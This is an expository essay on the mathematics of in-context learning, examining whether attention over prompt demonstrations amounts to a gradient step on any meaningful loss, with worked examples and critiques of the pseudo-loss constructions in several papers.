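# What loss the implicit in-context gradient step descends

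## How attending to examples can be written as a weight update

In in-context learning, a language model improves at a task by using examples in its prompt, with no change to its stored weights. For example, a prompt might contain a few film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review with no label. The model continues the text, often with the right label. Each input paired with its label is called a demonstration. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this ability in *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They specified every task purely as text, and on some tasks GPT-3 performed nearly as well as systems whose weights had been adjusted for the task.

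Machine learning models ordinarily learn from examples by changing their weights, so a similar improvement with fixed weights needs explaining. One explanation starts from an algebraic identity about attention, the operation that carries information from one part of the prompt to another. If we simplify attention slightly, adding demonstrations to the prompt has exactly the same effect as adding a term to a weight matrix. That term looks like a step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which has led to the idea that a model trains itself on its prompt as it reads. But gradient descent always reduces a loss, a number that measures how bad a model's outputs are, and the identity does not specify what that loss is.

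### Attention, with and without the softmax

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer revises these vectors in a sequence of layers. Attention is the only operation in those layers that lets one token's vector affect another's, so a demonstration can affect the final answer only through attention.

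An attention layer has three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which stay fixed once training ends. Multiplying a token's vector by each of them gives the token's query, key and value. To revise a token, the layer takes that token's query $q$ and computes its inner product with the key $k_i$ of every token up to that point (multiply matching entries, add the results). A mask hides later tokens. The softmax then turns these scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The output is the average of the values $v_i$ under those weights:

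$$\text{output}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q)}{\sum_j \exp(k_j\cdot q)}.$$

Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the key's dimension, so that large scores don't push the softmax into a region where training stalls. They run several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Neither detail affects the algebra below, which concerns a single head.

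Linear attention leaves out the softmax. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, used a version of it to make transformers cheaper on long texts. They replaced the exponential with an inner product of transformed queries and keys, and kept the division by a total. The barest version, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, describe as simply self-attention without the softmax, drops the transformation and the division too:

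$$\text{LinearAttn}(V,K,q)=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)=\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q.$$

The rest of this section depends on the second equals sign. The product $v_i k_i^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th entry of $v_i$ times the $b$-th entry of $k_i$. Multiplying this matrix by $q$ gives $v_i$ scaled by $k_i\cdot q$, which is the $i$-th term of the attention output. So one can add up the outer products before any query arrives and then apply the resulting matrix to the query.

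A small case makes this concrete. Take two tokens with keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and values $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and a query $(1,2)$. The scores are 1 and 3, so linear attention outputs $1\cdot(2,0)+3\cdot(0,3)=(2,9)$. Going the other way, the two outer products sum to

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\3&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and this matrix times $(1,2)$ is again $(2,9)$. With the softmax the same scores become weights of about 0.12 and 0.88, and the output is about $(0.24, 2.64)$. No fixed matrix of this size reproduces the softmax output for every query, because the exponential of $k\cdot q$ does not split into a part from the key and a part from the query unless one allows vectors with infinitely many entries.

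Katharopoulos and colleagues used this form for its speed. The model computes the sum of outer products once and reuses it for every query, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The sum matters for the theory of in-context learning because it turns a list of keys and values into something that looks like a weight matrix.

### A trained layer as attention over its training data

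The link to gradient descent comes from the opposite end, from a layer that really is undergoing training. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and outputs $y=Wx$. Suppose a loss $L$ scores that output. A gradient step changes every weight by minus the learning rate $\eta$, a small positive number, times the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Since $y_a=\sum_b W_{ab}x_b$, the weight $W_{ab}$ can affect the loss only through the output entry $y_a$, and the chain rule gives

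$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ab}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_a}\,x_b .$$

The matrix of these derivatives is the outer product of $\nabla_y L$, the vector of derivatives with respect to the output, and the input $x$. If we define the error signal as $e=-\eta\,\nabla_y L$, the gradient step adds $e\,x^\top$ to $W$.

With squared error, $L=\tfrac12\lVert y^*-Wx\rVert^2$ for a target $y^*$, the error signal is $\eta\,(y^*-Wx)$. The name makes sense here because the signal points from the layer's current output towards the target. When the output already equals the target, the signal is zero and the example doesn't change the weights.

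Train the layer on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$, starting from weights $W_0$, and the updates pile up:

$$W=W_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,x_t^\top .$$

This holds for one step on all the examples together, where every error signal comes from the outputs of $W_0$. It holds just as well for $T$ steps in a row, although each $e_t$ then depends on the weights as the earlier examples left them. Give the trained layer a new input $x$ and the grouping trick from linear attention runs in reverse:

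$$\begin{aligned}
Wx&=W_0x+\Big(\sum_t e_t\,x_t^\top\Big)x\\
&=W_0x+\sum_t e_t\,(x_t\cdot x)\\
&=W_0x+\text{LinearAttn}(E,X,x).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line substitutes for $W$, the second multiplies each outer product by $x$, and the third writes the sum as linear attention. The training inputs $X$ serve as keys, their error signals $E$ as values, and the new input as the query. A layer trained by gradient descent therefore outputs what its initial weights would have given, plus the sum of its training error signals, each weighted by the inner product of its training input with the new input. If the new input is orthogonal to every training input, these weights are all zero and training has no effect on the output.

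Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, state the result in these terms and say that none of the mathematics is new. They trace it to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, who proved that the perceptron, an early trainable classifier, can be seen as an instance of the potential functions method. The older result covers a single output, for which the weight matrix is just a vector. Irie and colleagues extended it to full matrices so that they could trace a network's prediction back to the training examples behind it. Running a network this way would be impractical because it requires storing an input and an error signal for every example in every pass over the data.

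Two of their remarks matter more for in-context learning than for their original purpose. Their general proposition is that any matrix that is a sum of outer products gives the same outputs as linear attention over the corresponding pairs of vectors, wherever those pairs came from. Gradient descent training is one way to produce such a sum, but the proposition doesn't require it. They also note that different pairs can give the same matrix. The two-by-two matrix above came from keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ with values $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$, but keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with values $(2,3)$ and $(0,3)$ also produce it. Someone who has only the matrix cannot tell which pairs went into it or whether any of them were errors.

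### Attention over demonstrations as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, took the identity and read it backwards. They start from a head inside a GPT model whose prompt holds some demonstrations followed by the input to be labelled. Let $X'$ be the matrix of vectors for the demonstration tokens, one column $x'_i$ per token, and $X$ the matrix for the tokens of the unlabelled input that come before the current one. The current token has query $q$, and the head attends to both groups, which $[X';X]$ joins into one matrix:

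$$\begin{aligned}
\text{output}&=W_V[X';X]\;\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[X';X])^\top q}{\sqrt d}\right)\\
&\approx W_V[X';X]\,(W_K[X';X])^\top q\\
&=W_VX\,(W_KX)^\top q+W_VX'\,(W_KX')^\top q\\
&=(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line is the only approximation. It removes the softmax and the scaling factor $\sqrt d$, which Dai and colleagues do for ease of what they call qualitative analysis. (Keeping the softmax is possible, at the price of a more elaborate implicit layer.) The third line separates the sum over tokens into the input's own tokens and the demonstrations' tokens, and the last line names the two pieces:

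$$W_{\text{ZSL}}=W_VX\,(W_KX)^\top,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{ICL}}=\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top .$$

ZSL stands for zero-shot learning, the setting with no demonstrations, and ICL stands for in-context learning. The term $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ corresponds to the trained layer's initial weights $W_0$, and $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ corresponds to its accumulated gradient steps. The demonstrations' keys correspond to the training inputs, and their values correspond to the error signals.

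$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is an unusual initial weight matrix because the model doesn't store it. It consists of value–key outer products from the unlabelled input, so it changes from one review to another and with each new token of the same review. It can be treated as a starting point because $W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q$ is what the simplified head would output if the prompt had no demonstrations. This is strictly true only in the model's first layer. In later layers, the tokens of the unlabelled input have already attended to the demonstrations, so the vectors in $X$ carry some information from them.

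The attention update sums over tokens rather than demonstrations. A twenty-token review with a one-token label therefore contributes twenty-one outer products, twenty of them from positions that hold no label. In the trained layer, by contrast, each term corresponds to one example and its error.

The combined matrix $W_{\text{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ is the head's implicit weight matrix. The head behaves as if it had updated this matrix, though an ordinary transformer neither stores nor changes one. Some architectures do store one. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) review a family of networks that update a weight matrix as each input arrives, while the parameters that control the updates stay frozen after training. Under linear attention, storing the matrix gives the same outputs as storing the list of keys and values.

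Dai and colleagues call the demonstrations' values meta-gradients, explicitly by analogy with the error signals. Other papers use that word for the whole update, so we call $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ the pseudo-gradient. It is a sum of outer products that we treat as if it were a gradient step.

### The missing loss

Irie and colleagues and Dai and colleagues use the same algebra in opposite directions, starting from different information. Irie and colleagues begin with a layer trained on a loss. They differentiate the loss to get the error signals, use those to form the outer products, and arrive at the attention formula. Dai and colleagues begin with the values, each of which is $W_V$ times a token's vector, and $W_V$ was fixed before the prompt was written. Their derivation contains no target, learning rate or loss for the implicit layer. It shows that the demonstrations add a sum of outer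 products to the implicit weights, which is also the form a gradient step would take, but it does not show that this sum is the gradient of any particular loss.

They nonetheless list "Both Perform Gradient Descent" first among the properties that in-context learning shares with finetuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Their paper does use the standard loss for predicting the next token, but only for the explicit finetuning that they run for comparison in their experiments. Nothing in the derivation connects that loss to the implicit step. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, made the same complaint, calling the comparison "more of a formal resemblance" while the loss function and the training data remain unspecified. The complaint shows only that nobody had yet produced a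 suitable loss for this derivation, not that none exists. It still matters because the gradient-descent reading remains in common use. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, obtains a family of linear attention layers by varying the gradient-descent rule.

The training loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. Gradient descent on this loss sets $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and all the other stored weights before the model receives a prompt. An inner loss would instead be defined on the contents of one prompt, and the implicit weights would reduce it as the model processes that prompt. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes the same division as an outer loop of gradient-based training and an inner loop that, during use, adapts the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

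Sun and colleagues build layers in which both losses are explicit. Each layer contains a small model with weights $W$ and, as text comes in, takes real gradient steps on $W$ to reduce an inner loss whose general form the designers chose. An outer loop trains the rest of the network on next-token prediction. For an ordinary transformer, people specify only the training loss. A low training loss means that the stored weights, including $W_V$, produce values that help prediction, but those values need not be the error signals of any loss on the demonstrations.

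We still need to find a loss for the implicit weights. Its derivative with respect to their output on each demonstration token's key must be minus that token's value, up to a learning rate. If such a loss exists, we also need to know whether the demonstration labels enter it as targets, so that the step brings the implicit layer's predictions closer to those labels.

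## When a weight update counts as descending a loss

Some loss always fits the implicit step, and it takes one line to write down. Let $G$ be the matrix that the step adds to the weights. For linear attention over demonstrations, $G$ is the pseudo-gradient. Define

$$L(W)=-\operatorname{trace}(G^\top W)=-\sum_{a,b}G_{ab}W_{ab}.$$

The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and here it multiplies matching entries of $G$ and $W$ and adds the results. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $W_{ab}$ is $-G_{ab}$, so a gradient step with learning rate 1 adds $G$ to the weights. For a learning rate of $\eta$, $G/\eta$ replaces $G$ in the loss. We call $L$ the linear pseudo-loss. For attention, we can rewrite it as the agreement objective, which measures how well each value lines up with the implicit weights' output on its key.

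The construction works for any fixed matrix. In the earlier two-token example, the outer products summed to a matrix $G$ with rows $(2,0)$ and $(3,3)$, so $L(W)=-(2W_{11}+3W_{21}+3W_{22})$. Starting from zero weights, the loss falls from 0 to −22 to −44, and it keeps falling by 22 a step because a linear function has the same slope everywhere and no lowest point. If each step subtracted $G$ instead, it would descend $-L$. An update therefore descends some linear pseudo-loss whether it improves or worsens the model's predictions, so the claim that in-context learning descends a loss is informative only if we know which loss.

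### A prompt as a patch to the MLP

Dai and colleagues had to drop the softmax to get their implicit weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, keep it by looking at the layer after attention. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately, first multiplying it by a stored matrix $W$. An attention layer and its MLP together form a transformer block. Dherin and colleagues ask what change to $W$ would affect the block's output in the same way as the prompt does.

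Let $x$ be the last token, called the query token, whose output gives the prediction. Write $A(x)$ for the attention layer's output when the block receives $x$ alone, and $A(C,x)$ for its output when the context $C$ comes first. The difference between them is the context vector:

$$\delta A=A(C,x)-A(x).$$

With the context present, the MLP computes $W A(C,x)$. To get the same result without the context, we need a patch $\Delta W$ such that $(W+\Delta W)A(x)=W A(C,x)$, which simplifies to $\Delta W\,A(x)=W\,\delta A$. Many matrices satisfy this, since one can always add a matrix that sends $A(x)$ to zero. The smallest solution, in the sense that the sum of its squared entries is lowest, is

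$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

This is a single outer product, so it has rank one. For example, let $A(x)=(2,0)$ and $A(C,x)=(2,1)$, and let $W$ have rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,3)$. The context vector is $(0,1)$, which $W$ maps to $(1,3)$, and the patch has rows $(0.5,0)$ and $(1.5,0)$. The patched matrix maps $(2,0)$ to $(3,3)$, which is what the original $W$ gives for $(2,1)$. But the patch is tied to this query. If a different query token had attention output $(0,1)$, the patch would not change the result, even if the context should affect the answer.

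Dherin and colleagues checked the formula on small transformers they had trained to do linear regression in context. In a ten-block model, the patched blocks run without the prompt matched the original blocks run with it to within about $10^{-6}$. The formula also worked when they replaced attention with a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads its inputs one at a time. Blocks with skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, need a second patch, applied to a bias vector at the end of the MLP.

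These checks confirm an identity that could hardly have failed. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every token position and every block. In this general form, the patch is $W(g-f)f^\top/\lVert f\rVert^2$, where $f$ and $g$ are the MLP's inputs without and with the context. It has rank one for any $g$ and any nonzero $f$. Even if the two vectors came from unrelated sentences, adding the patch to $W$ would make it map $f$ to $Wg$. So the existence of a patch is not evidence that the model has learned something from its prompt.

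### A new loss for every token

The link to gradient descent comes when Dherin and colleagues add the context one token at a time. Let $W_0$ be the stored matrix and $W_i$ the matrix after the patch for the first $i$ context tokens. Write $a_i$ for the attention output when only those $i$ tokens precede the query, so that $a_0=A(x)$. Every patch contains the same factor $A(x)^\top$, so the change from one to the next is simple:

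$$W_{i+1}=W_i-h\,\Delta_i,\qquad h=\frac{1}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2},$$

$$\Delta_i=W_0\,(a_i-a_{i+1})\,a_0^\top .$$

Their Proposition 2.6 presents this as a gradient step with learning rate $h$ on the loss $L_i(W)=\operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W)$. This is the linear pseudo-loss again, with $G=-\Delta_i$. To write it down, we need the attention output before and after the new token. Those two outputs already determine the update, so we can't use the loss to predict anything we didn't already know.

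The trace loss also changes with each token. The loss in ordinary stochastic gradient descent changes at each step too, because each step uses a different training example. But those losses all come from one formula, such as squared error, and their total has a minimum that fits the examples as well as possible. The total of the trace losses is another linear function. Each trace loss also depends on the query, since $x$ appears in every $\Delta_i$. On this account, a model given the same demonstrations but different queries descends different losses, although the demonstrations define a single task.

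Dherin and colleagues also measured the size of these steps in a trained regression model, averaging over 100 trials. The steps shrank as the context grew, which they took to be what one expects from gradient descent as it converges. I think the softmax is a likelier reason. Because a softmax head averages values, a new token with weight $\alpha$ moves the output by $\alpha$ times the difference between its value and the old average. When the weights are spread fairly evenly over $i$ tokens, $\alpha$ is about $1/i$, so the steps shrink whether or not the labels make sense. The trace losses can't explain the shrinking either. They are linear, so each has the same slope everywhere, and the steps get smaller only because each new token brings a flatter loss. In the version with a recurrent network, which doesn't average over its inputs in this way, the steps did not settle.

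In the 2026 revision of their paper, Dherin and colleagues concede, in a remark that follows the proposition (Remark 2.7), that the gradient form is algebraic. A companion paper with three of the same authors is less guarded. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the patches to the designs of current open models such as Llama and Gemma, and describe the resulting weight shifts as "not merely algebraic rearrangements" because one can write them as gradient steps. In a Llama-style block, two matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, receive the MLP's input and a third, $W_{\text{down}}$, produces its output. The loss has one trace term for each:

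$$\begin{aligned}
L_i=&-\operatorname{trace}(\Delta_{\text{gate},i}^\top W_{\text{gate}})-\operatorname{trace}(\Delta_{\text{up},i}^\top W_{\text{up}})\\
&-\operatorname{trace}(\Delta_{\text{down},i}^\top W_{\text{down}}).
\end{aligned}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the desired change to its matrix, up to a learning rate. Goldwaser and colleagues call this kind of function a pseudo-loss. For Gemma-style blocks, they add a similar term for a vector that rescales the MLP's output.

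The added matrix $\Delta_{\text{down},i}$ contains an MLP activation that Goldwaser and colleagues compute from the full context, so the loss for the first token can't be defined until the model has read the last one. The Gemma-style version also holds a normalised vector at its final value throughout, and they note that the steps would not otherwise add up to the right patch. A learner that worked through the prompt one token at a time could not descend these losses.

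Their experiments show that the construction doesn't need a task with labels either. One prompt asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They recomputed the patches for each new token, and in 32-bit arithmetic the patched model chose the same tokens without the prompt as the original model did with it. At lower precision the agreement was 87.5%, and a more stable form of the patch raised it to 100%. The prompt contains no demonstrations, yet it has a full set of trace losses. Goldwaser and colleagues also observe that infinitely many patches would give the same output, and each would have its own pseudo-loss. They list as a limitation that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm. I think that is the right reading, and it seems hard to reconcile with the stronger phrase.

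### The least-squares reply

Against the charge that their result is only algebra, Dherin and colleagues argue that with specially chosen weights, the same update becomes one full-batch gradient step on a least-squares loss, which means the step uses all the demonstrations together. A version with a single output shows how this can happen.

Let each demonstration be one token $(x_i,y_i)$ that holds an input and its label, and let the query token be $(x,0)$. Use linear attention, let the query token attend only to the demonstrations, and add the token's own vector back to the attention output. Now choose the attention weights so that the score between a demonstration and the query is $x_i\cdot x$, and so that the demonstration's value is $(0,\ \eta(y_i-w_0\cdot x_i))$ for some fixed vector $w_0$. The attention outputs are then

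$$A(x)=(x,\,0),\qquad A(C,x)=\Big(x,\ \eta\sum_i (y_i-w_0\cdot x_i)(x_i\cdot x)\Big).$$

Finally, let the MLP's first matrix be the single row $W=(w_0,1)$. Without context it gives the prediction $w_0\cdot x$. The context changes that prediction by

$$W\,\delta A=\eta\sum_i (y_i-w_0\cdot x_i)(x_i\cdot x)=\Delta w\cdot x,$$

$$\Delta w=\eta\sum_i (y_i-w_0\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

The vector $\Delta w$ is the gradient step from $w_0$ on $\tfrac12\sum_i(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2$, the squared error summed over the demonstrations, with each label $y_i$ as a target.

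In this version, adding $\Delta w$ to $w_0$ is a valid patch, though usually not the minimal one. The minimal patch keeps only the part of $\Delta w$ that points along $x$. Both give the right prediction for this query, but only $\Delta w$ stays the same when the query changes, so $\Delta w$ is the one we could reasonably call something learned about the task.

The special case shows that attention can take a gradient step on a loss that can be written down from the demonstrations alone. This depends on the choice of weights, since the values are residuals only because we put $w_0$ into the value matrix by hand. With most other value matrices, the update would still be a gradient step on the trace loss but not on the squared error. Earlier constructions had already found attention weights for which the step reduces squared error, but experiments are needed to tell whether ordinary training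 produces such weights.

Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit patch with real finetuning in an experiment. They trained a one-block transformer on prompts containing 50 input–label pairs, with two-dimensional inputs and labels given by a linear function that differed between prompts. They then drew a new linear function and used its examples in two ways. For finetuning, they took one gradient step per example, in order, changing only the MLP's first matrix. The learning rate was 0.01 in the paper's original version and tuned in the revision. For the implicit update, they put the same examples in the context and computed the patch. After each additional example, they measured both models' error on a held-out query, averaging over 100 trials. They report the results as two curves, both of which fall, and describe the processes as different but minimising the loss in similar ways.

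This is weak evidence about the mechanism. By the paper's own theorem, the patched model makes exactly the same predictions as the unpatched model does with the examples in its prompt. One of the two curves is therefore the model's ordinary in-context error, which would fall for any model that had learned to do regression in context, whatever its method. The task also makes it hard to tell methods apart, because the labels contain no noise and the inputs have two dimensions, so two examples normally determine the function exactly. A stronger test would have compared the implicit update directly with the finetuning update, or checked whether both responded in the same way to a changed label.

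### What would make the claim substantial

One can turn the differences between the trace losses and the least-squares case into tests for any proposed inner loss. The most basic test is whether one can state the loss before seeing the update. Squared error on the demonstrations passes because it needs only the inputs, the labels and a starting prediction, so its gradient step may turn out not to match the layer's update. A trace loss fails because its coefficients are the update, which guarantees a match.

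The loss should also depend on the labels in the right way. Showing only that it depends on them is weak evidence, because attention outputs usually change when a label changes, and the trace losses change with them. Squared error gives a much more specific prediction, that raising the label $y_i$ by 1 with everything else fixed should change the step by exactly $\eta\,x_i$. If correct labels are replaced with wrong ones, the step should move the model's predictions towards the wrong ones. An update that was the same under both sets of labels might still help the model, perhaps by providing information about the kind of text to come, but it would not be reducing the model's error on those labels.

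Then there is the matter of where the loss would lead. It should have a minimum, and the weights at that minimum should solve the task. A linear pseudo-loss has no minimum unless $G$ is zero. It is easy to manufacture a loss that does have one, though, such as

$$\tfrac12\lVert W-(W_0+G)\rVert^2,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Its gradient at $W_0$ is $-G$, so one step with learning rate 1 goes straight to the bottom. But the bottom is simply wherever the update happened to land, and it is a good solution only if the update was already good. For squared error on enough noise-free examples of a linear function, the minimum is the function itself.

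Finally, the same loss should account for later steps. Take one example with input 1 and label 1, and start from a weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. Repeated steps on squared error give predictions of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, each closing half of the remaining gap. The linear pseudo-loss fitted to the first step gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, overshooting the target on the third step. The two losses give the same first step, so that step can't distinguish them. The least-squares case above doesn't settle this, because a single attention layer supplies only one step. A test would need a model that has several layers or processes the same demonstrations repeatedly, and would have to check that the later updates shrink as the residuals do.

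### Updates that depend on the current weights

Asking for one loss to cover every step puts a mathematical restriction on the update. Let $U(W)$ be the update that a rule produces when the current weights are $W$. If $U=-\nabla L$ for some smooth loss $L$, then for every pair of weights $W_{ab}$ and $W_{cd}$,

$$\frac{\partial U_{ab}}{\partial W_{cd}}=\frac{\partial U_{cd}}{\partial W_{ab}} .$$

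Both sides equal minus the second derivative of $L$ with respect to the two weights, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Conversely, if $U$ varies smoothly over all possible $W$ and meets this symmetry condition, then a loss exists. A fixed update $G$ meets this condition because all its derivatives are zero, which again shows why the linear pseudo-loss is always available.

Consider an update that starts from the squared-error step and mixes the entries of the residual through a matrix $M$:

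$$U(W)=M(y-Wx)\,x^\top .$$

Here $M$ acts as a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales and mixes the directions of a gradient step. The derivative of $U_{ab}$ with respect to $W_{cd}$ is $-M_{ac}\,x_b\,x_d$. Swapping the two weights gives $-M_{ca}\,x_b\,x_d$. For a nonzero input, these derivatives agree for every pair of weights only if $M$ is symmetric, in which case the loss is $\tfrac12(y-Wx)^\top M(y-Wx)$.

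If $M$ rotates the residual by 90 degrees, the update does not descend any loss. Each small step moves the prediction at right angles to its error, so in the limit of very small steps the prediction circles the target and returns to where it started. A loss that decreased all the way around would have to be lower at the end than at the start, which is impossible because they are the same point.

Being the gradient of a loss and reducing squared error are separate properties, however. With two outputs, all four combinations occur:

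| $M$ | Is the update a gradient? | What small steps do to the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | Yes, of a weighted squared error | Reduce it |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$ | Yes, of a loss with no minimum | Shrink the first output's error and enlarge the second's |
| $\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | No | Leave it unchanged, in the limit of very small steps |
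| $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | No | Reduce it, along a spiral |

The last row matters for experiments because a trained layer could steadily bring its predictions closer to the labels without following the gradient of any loss. Finding that an update fails the symmetry condition would therefore rule out gradient descent, but not the weaker claim that the layer uses the labels.

Dherin and colleagues supply a case to try the condition on. As an alternative to patching for a growing context, they remove context tokens from the front one at a time and transfer each into the weights. If $\delta$ is the change in attention output that the removed token accounts for, and $a$ is the attention output that remains, the update is

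$$U(W)=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Now the update depends on the current weights. According to the paper's original version, gradient steps cannot in general represent this process. They can exactly when the symmetry condition holds, which requires $\delta_d\,a_b=\delta_b\,a_d$ for all $b$ and $d$, so $\delta$ must be a multiple of $a$. A token would have to lengthen or shorten the attention output without changing its direction. Even then, if $\delta=\lambda a$, the loss is $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert Wa\rVert^2/\lVert a\rVert^2$. This loss depends on $W$ only through the length of the MLP's first-stage output, and it contains no label as a target.

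## The key–value agreement objective that fits any attention layer

For attention over demonstrations, one can read the linear pseudo-loss as a loss on keys and values. Ren and Liu derived this loss because they thought Dai and colleagues had specified neither the loss nor the training data. They wanted a result that kept the softmax and held for any layer weights. Other researchers had already built attention layers that take gradient steps on a regression loss, but those used linear attention, hand-set weights and tokens that each joined an input to its label.

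### A dual model for softmax attention

To keep the softmax, Ren and Liu allow the infinitely long vectors needed to split $\exp(k\cdot q)$ into a part from the key and a part from the query. When keys and queries are single numbers, the power series of the exponential gives the split directly:

$$\exp(kq)=1+kq+\frac{(kq)^2}{2}+\frac{(kq)^3}{6}+\dots=\phi(k)\cdot\phi(q),$$

$$\phi(x)=\Big(1,\;x,\;\frac{x^2}{\sqrt2},\;\frac{x^3}{\sqrt6},\;\dots\Big).$$

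For longer vectors, $\phi$ lists suitably scaled products of their entries. A function that equals an inner product of transformed inputs is called a kernel, and $\phi$ is its feature map.

Let the $N$ demonstration tokens have keys $k_i=W_Kx_i$ and values $v_i=W_Vx_i$, and let the tokens of the unlabelled input have keys $k'_j$ and values $v'_j$. With the scaling factor $\sqrt d$ absorbed into the keys, the softmax output for a query $q$ is

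$$h=\frac1D\Big[\sum_j v'_j\,\phi(k'_j)^\top+\sum_{i=1}^N v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top\Big]\phi(q),$$

where $D$ is the total that the softmax divides by:

$$D=\sum_j\exp(k'_j\cdot q)+\sum_{i=1}^N\exp(k_i\cdot q).$$

Now take a separate model $f(x)=W\phi(x)$, which Ren and Liu call the dual model of the attention layer. Its starting weights $W_0$ are the first sum in the brackets divided by $D$. Its loss is

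$$L(W)=-\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_{i=1}^N v_i^\top\,W\phi(k_i).$$

The derivative of each term with respect to $W$ is an outer product, so one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$W_0-\eta\nabla L=W_0+\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^N v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top .$$

Multiplying this matrix by $\phi(q)$ gives exactly $h$ (their Theorem 3.1). The learning rate doesn't affect the result because the factor of $1/\eta$ in the loss cancels it.

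Apart from the factor in front, $L$ is the agreement objective, the negative sum of the inner products between each value and the dual model's output on the matching key. The loss therefore falls as values and outputs line up. The proof uses no property of the weight matrices, so the theorem applies to any attention layer, including, as Ren and Liu point out, one with random weights.

### What the dual model trains on

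The training set consists of the pairs $(W_Kx_i,\,W_Vx_i)$, one for each demonstration token. Ren and Liu call the values the "labels" of these pairs, but they are labels only for the dual model. In the film-review prompt, even every "the" and every full stop has a pair. The key and value for the word "positive" both come from that token's vector, so no pair has a review as its input and "positive" as its target.

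Ren and Liu call this process self-supervised, meaning that the training targets come from the data themselves, because the attention mechanism determines the loss and no token needs a true label. They find this intuitively reasonable, since nobody instructs a model to minimise cross-entropy or any other explicit objective while it processes a prompt.

They compare the process with contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph. Here the key and the value are two versions of one token, and the dual model learns to map the key towards the value. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. Contrastive methods usually train the networks that produce the representations, then discard the small predictor that maps one representation to the other. In the dual model, $W_K$ and $W_V$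 stay fixed, only the predictor is trained, and it gives the answer.

### A loss without residuals or a minimum

The agreement objective is a linear pseudo-loss, so its gradient is the same at every $W$. Its error signal for a pair is $v_i/D$ regardless of the model's current output, whereas the residual $v_i-W\phi(k_i)$ would be zero once the model had fitted the pair.

The two-token example from earlier shows the difference. Drop the softmax, so that $\phi(k)=k$ and $D=1$. The keys are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the values are $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$. The matrix

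$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

maps each key exactly to its value. Its agreement loss, with $\eta=1$, is −13. One more step lowers the loss to −35 but moves the two outputs to $(4,3)$ and $(2,9)$, so the step has ruined a perfect fit. Starting from zero weights, a single step gives outputs of $(2,3)$ and $(2,6)$, and the summed squared distance to the values rises from 13 to 22. A small enough step would have reduced both losses, since their gradients coincide at zero weights.

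Ren and Liu liken their loss to cosine similarity, but cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the vectors and can't exceed 1. They later concede that without this division, optimisation could drive the loss to minus infinity. An attention layer avoids this because it takes only one step and outputs an average of values, which can't be longer than the longest of them.

Limiting the size of $W$, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, also gives the objective a minimum. A linear function under such a limit is lowest in the direction of steepest descent, so the best $W$ is the pseudo-gradient scaled to the maximum size. Ren and Liu argue that this $W$ can solve the task. Their example is linear regression, with weights set so that each key holds an input $x_i$ and each value holds its label $y_i=w\cdot x_i$. They say that if the dual model's weights can be no larger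 than $w$, the optimum is $w$ itself.

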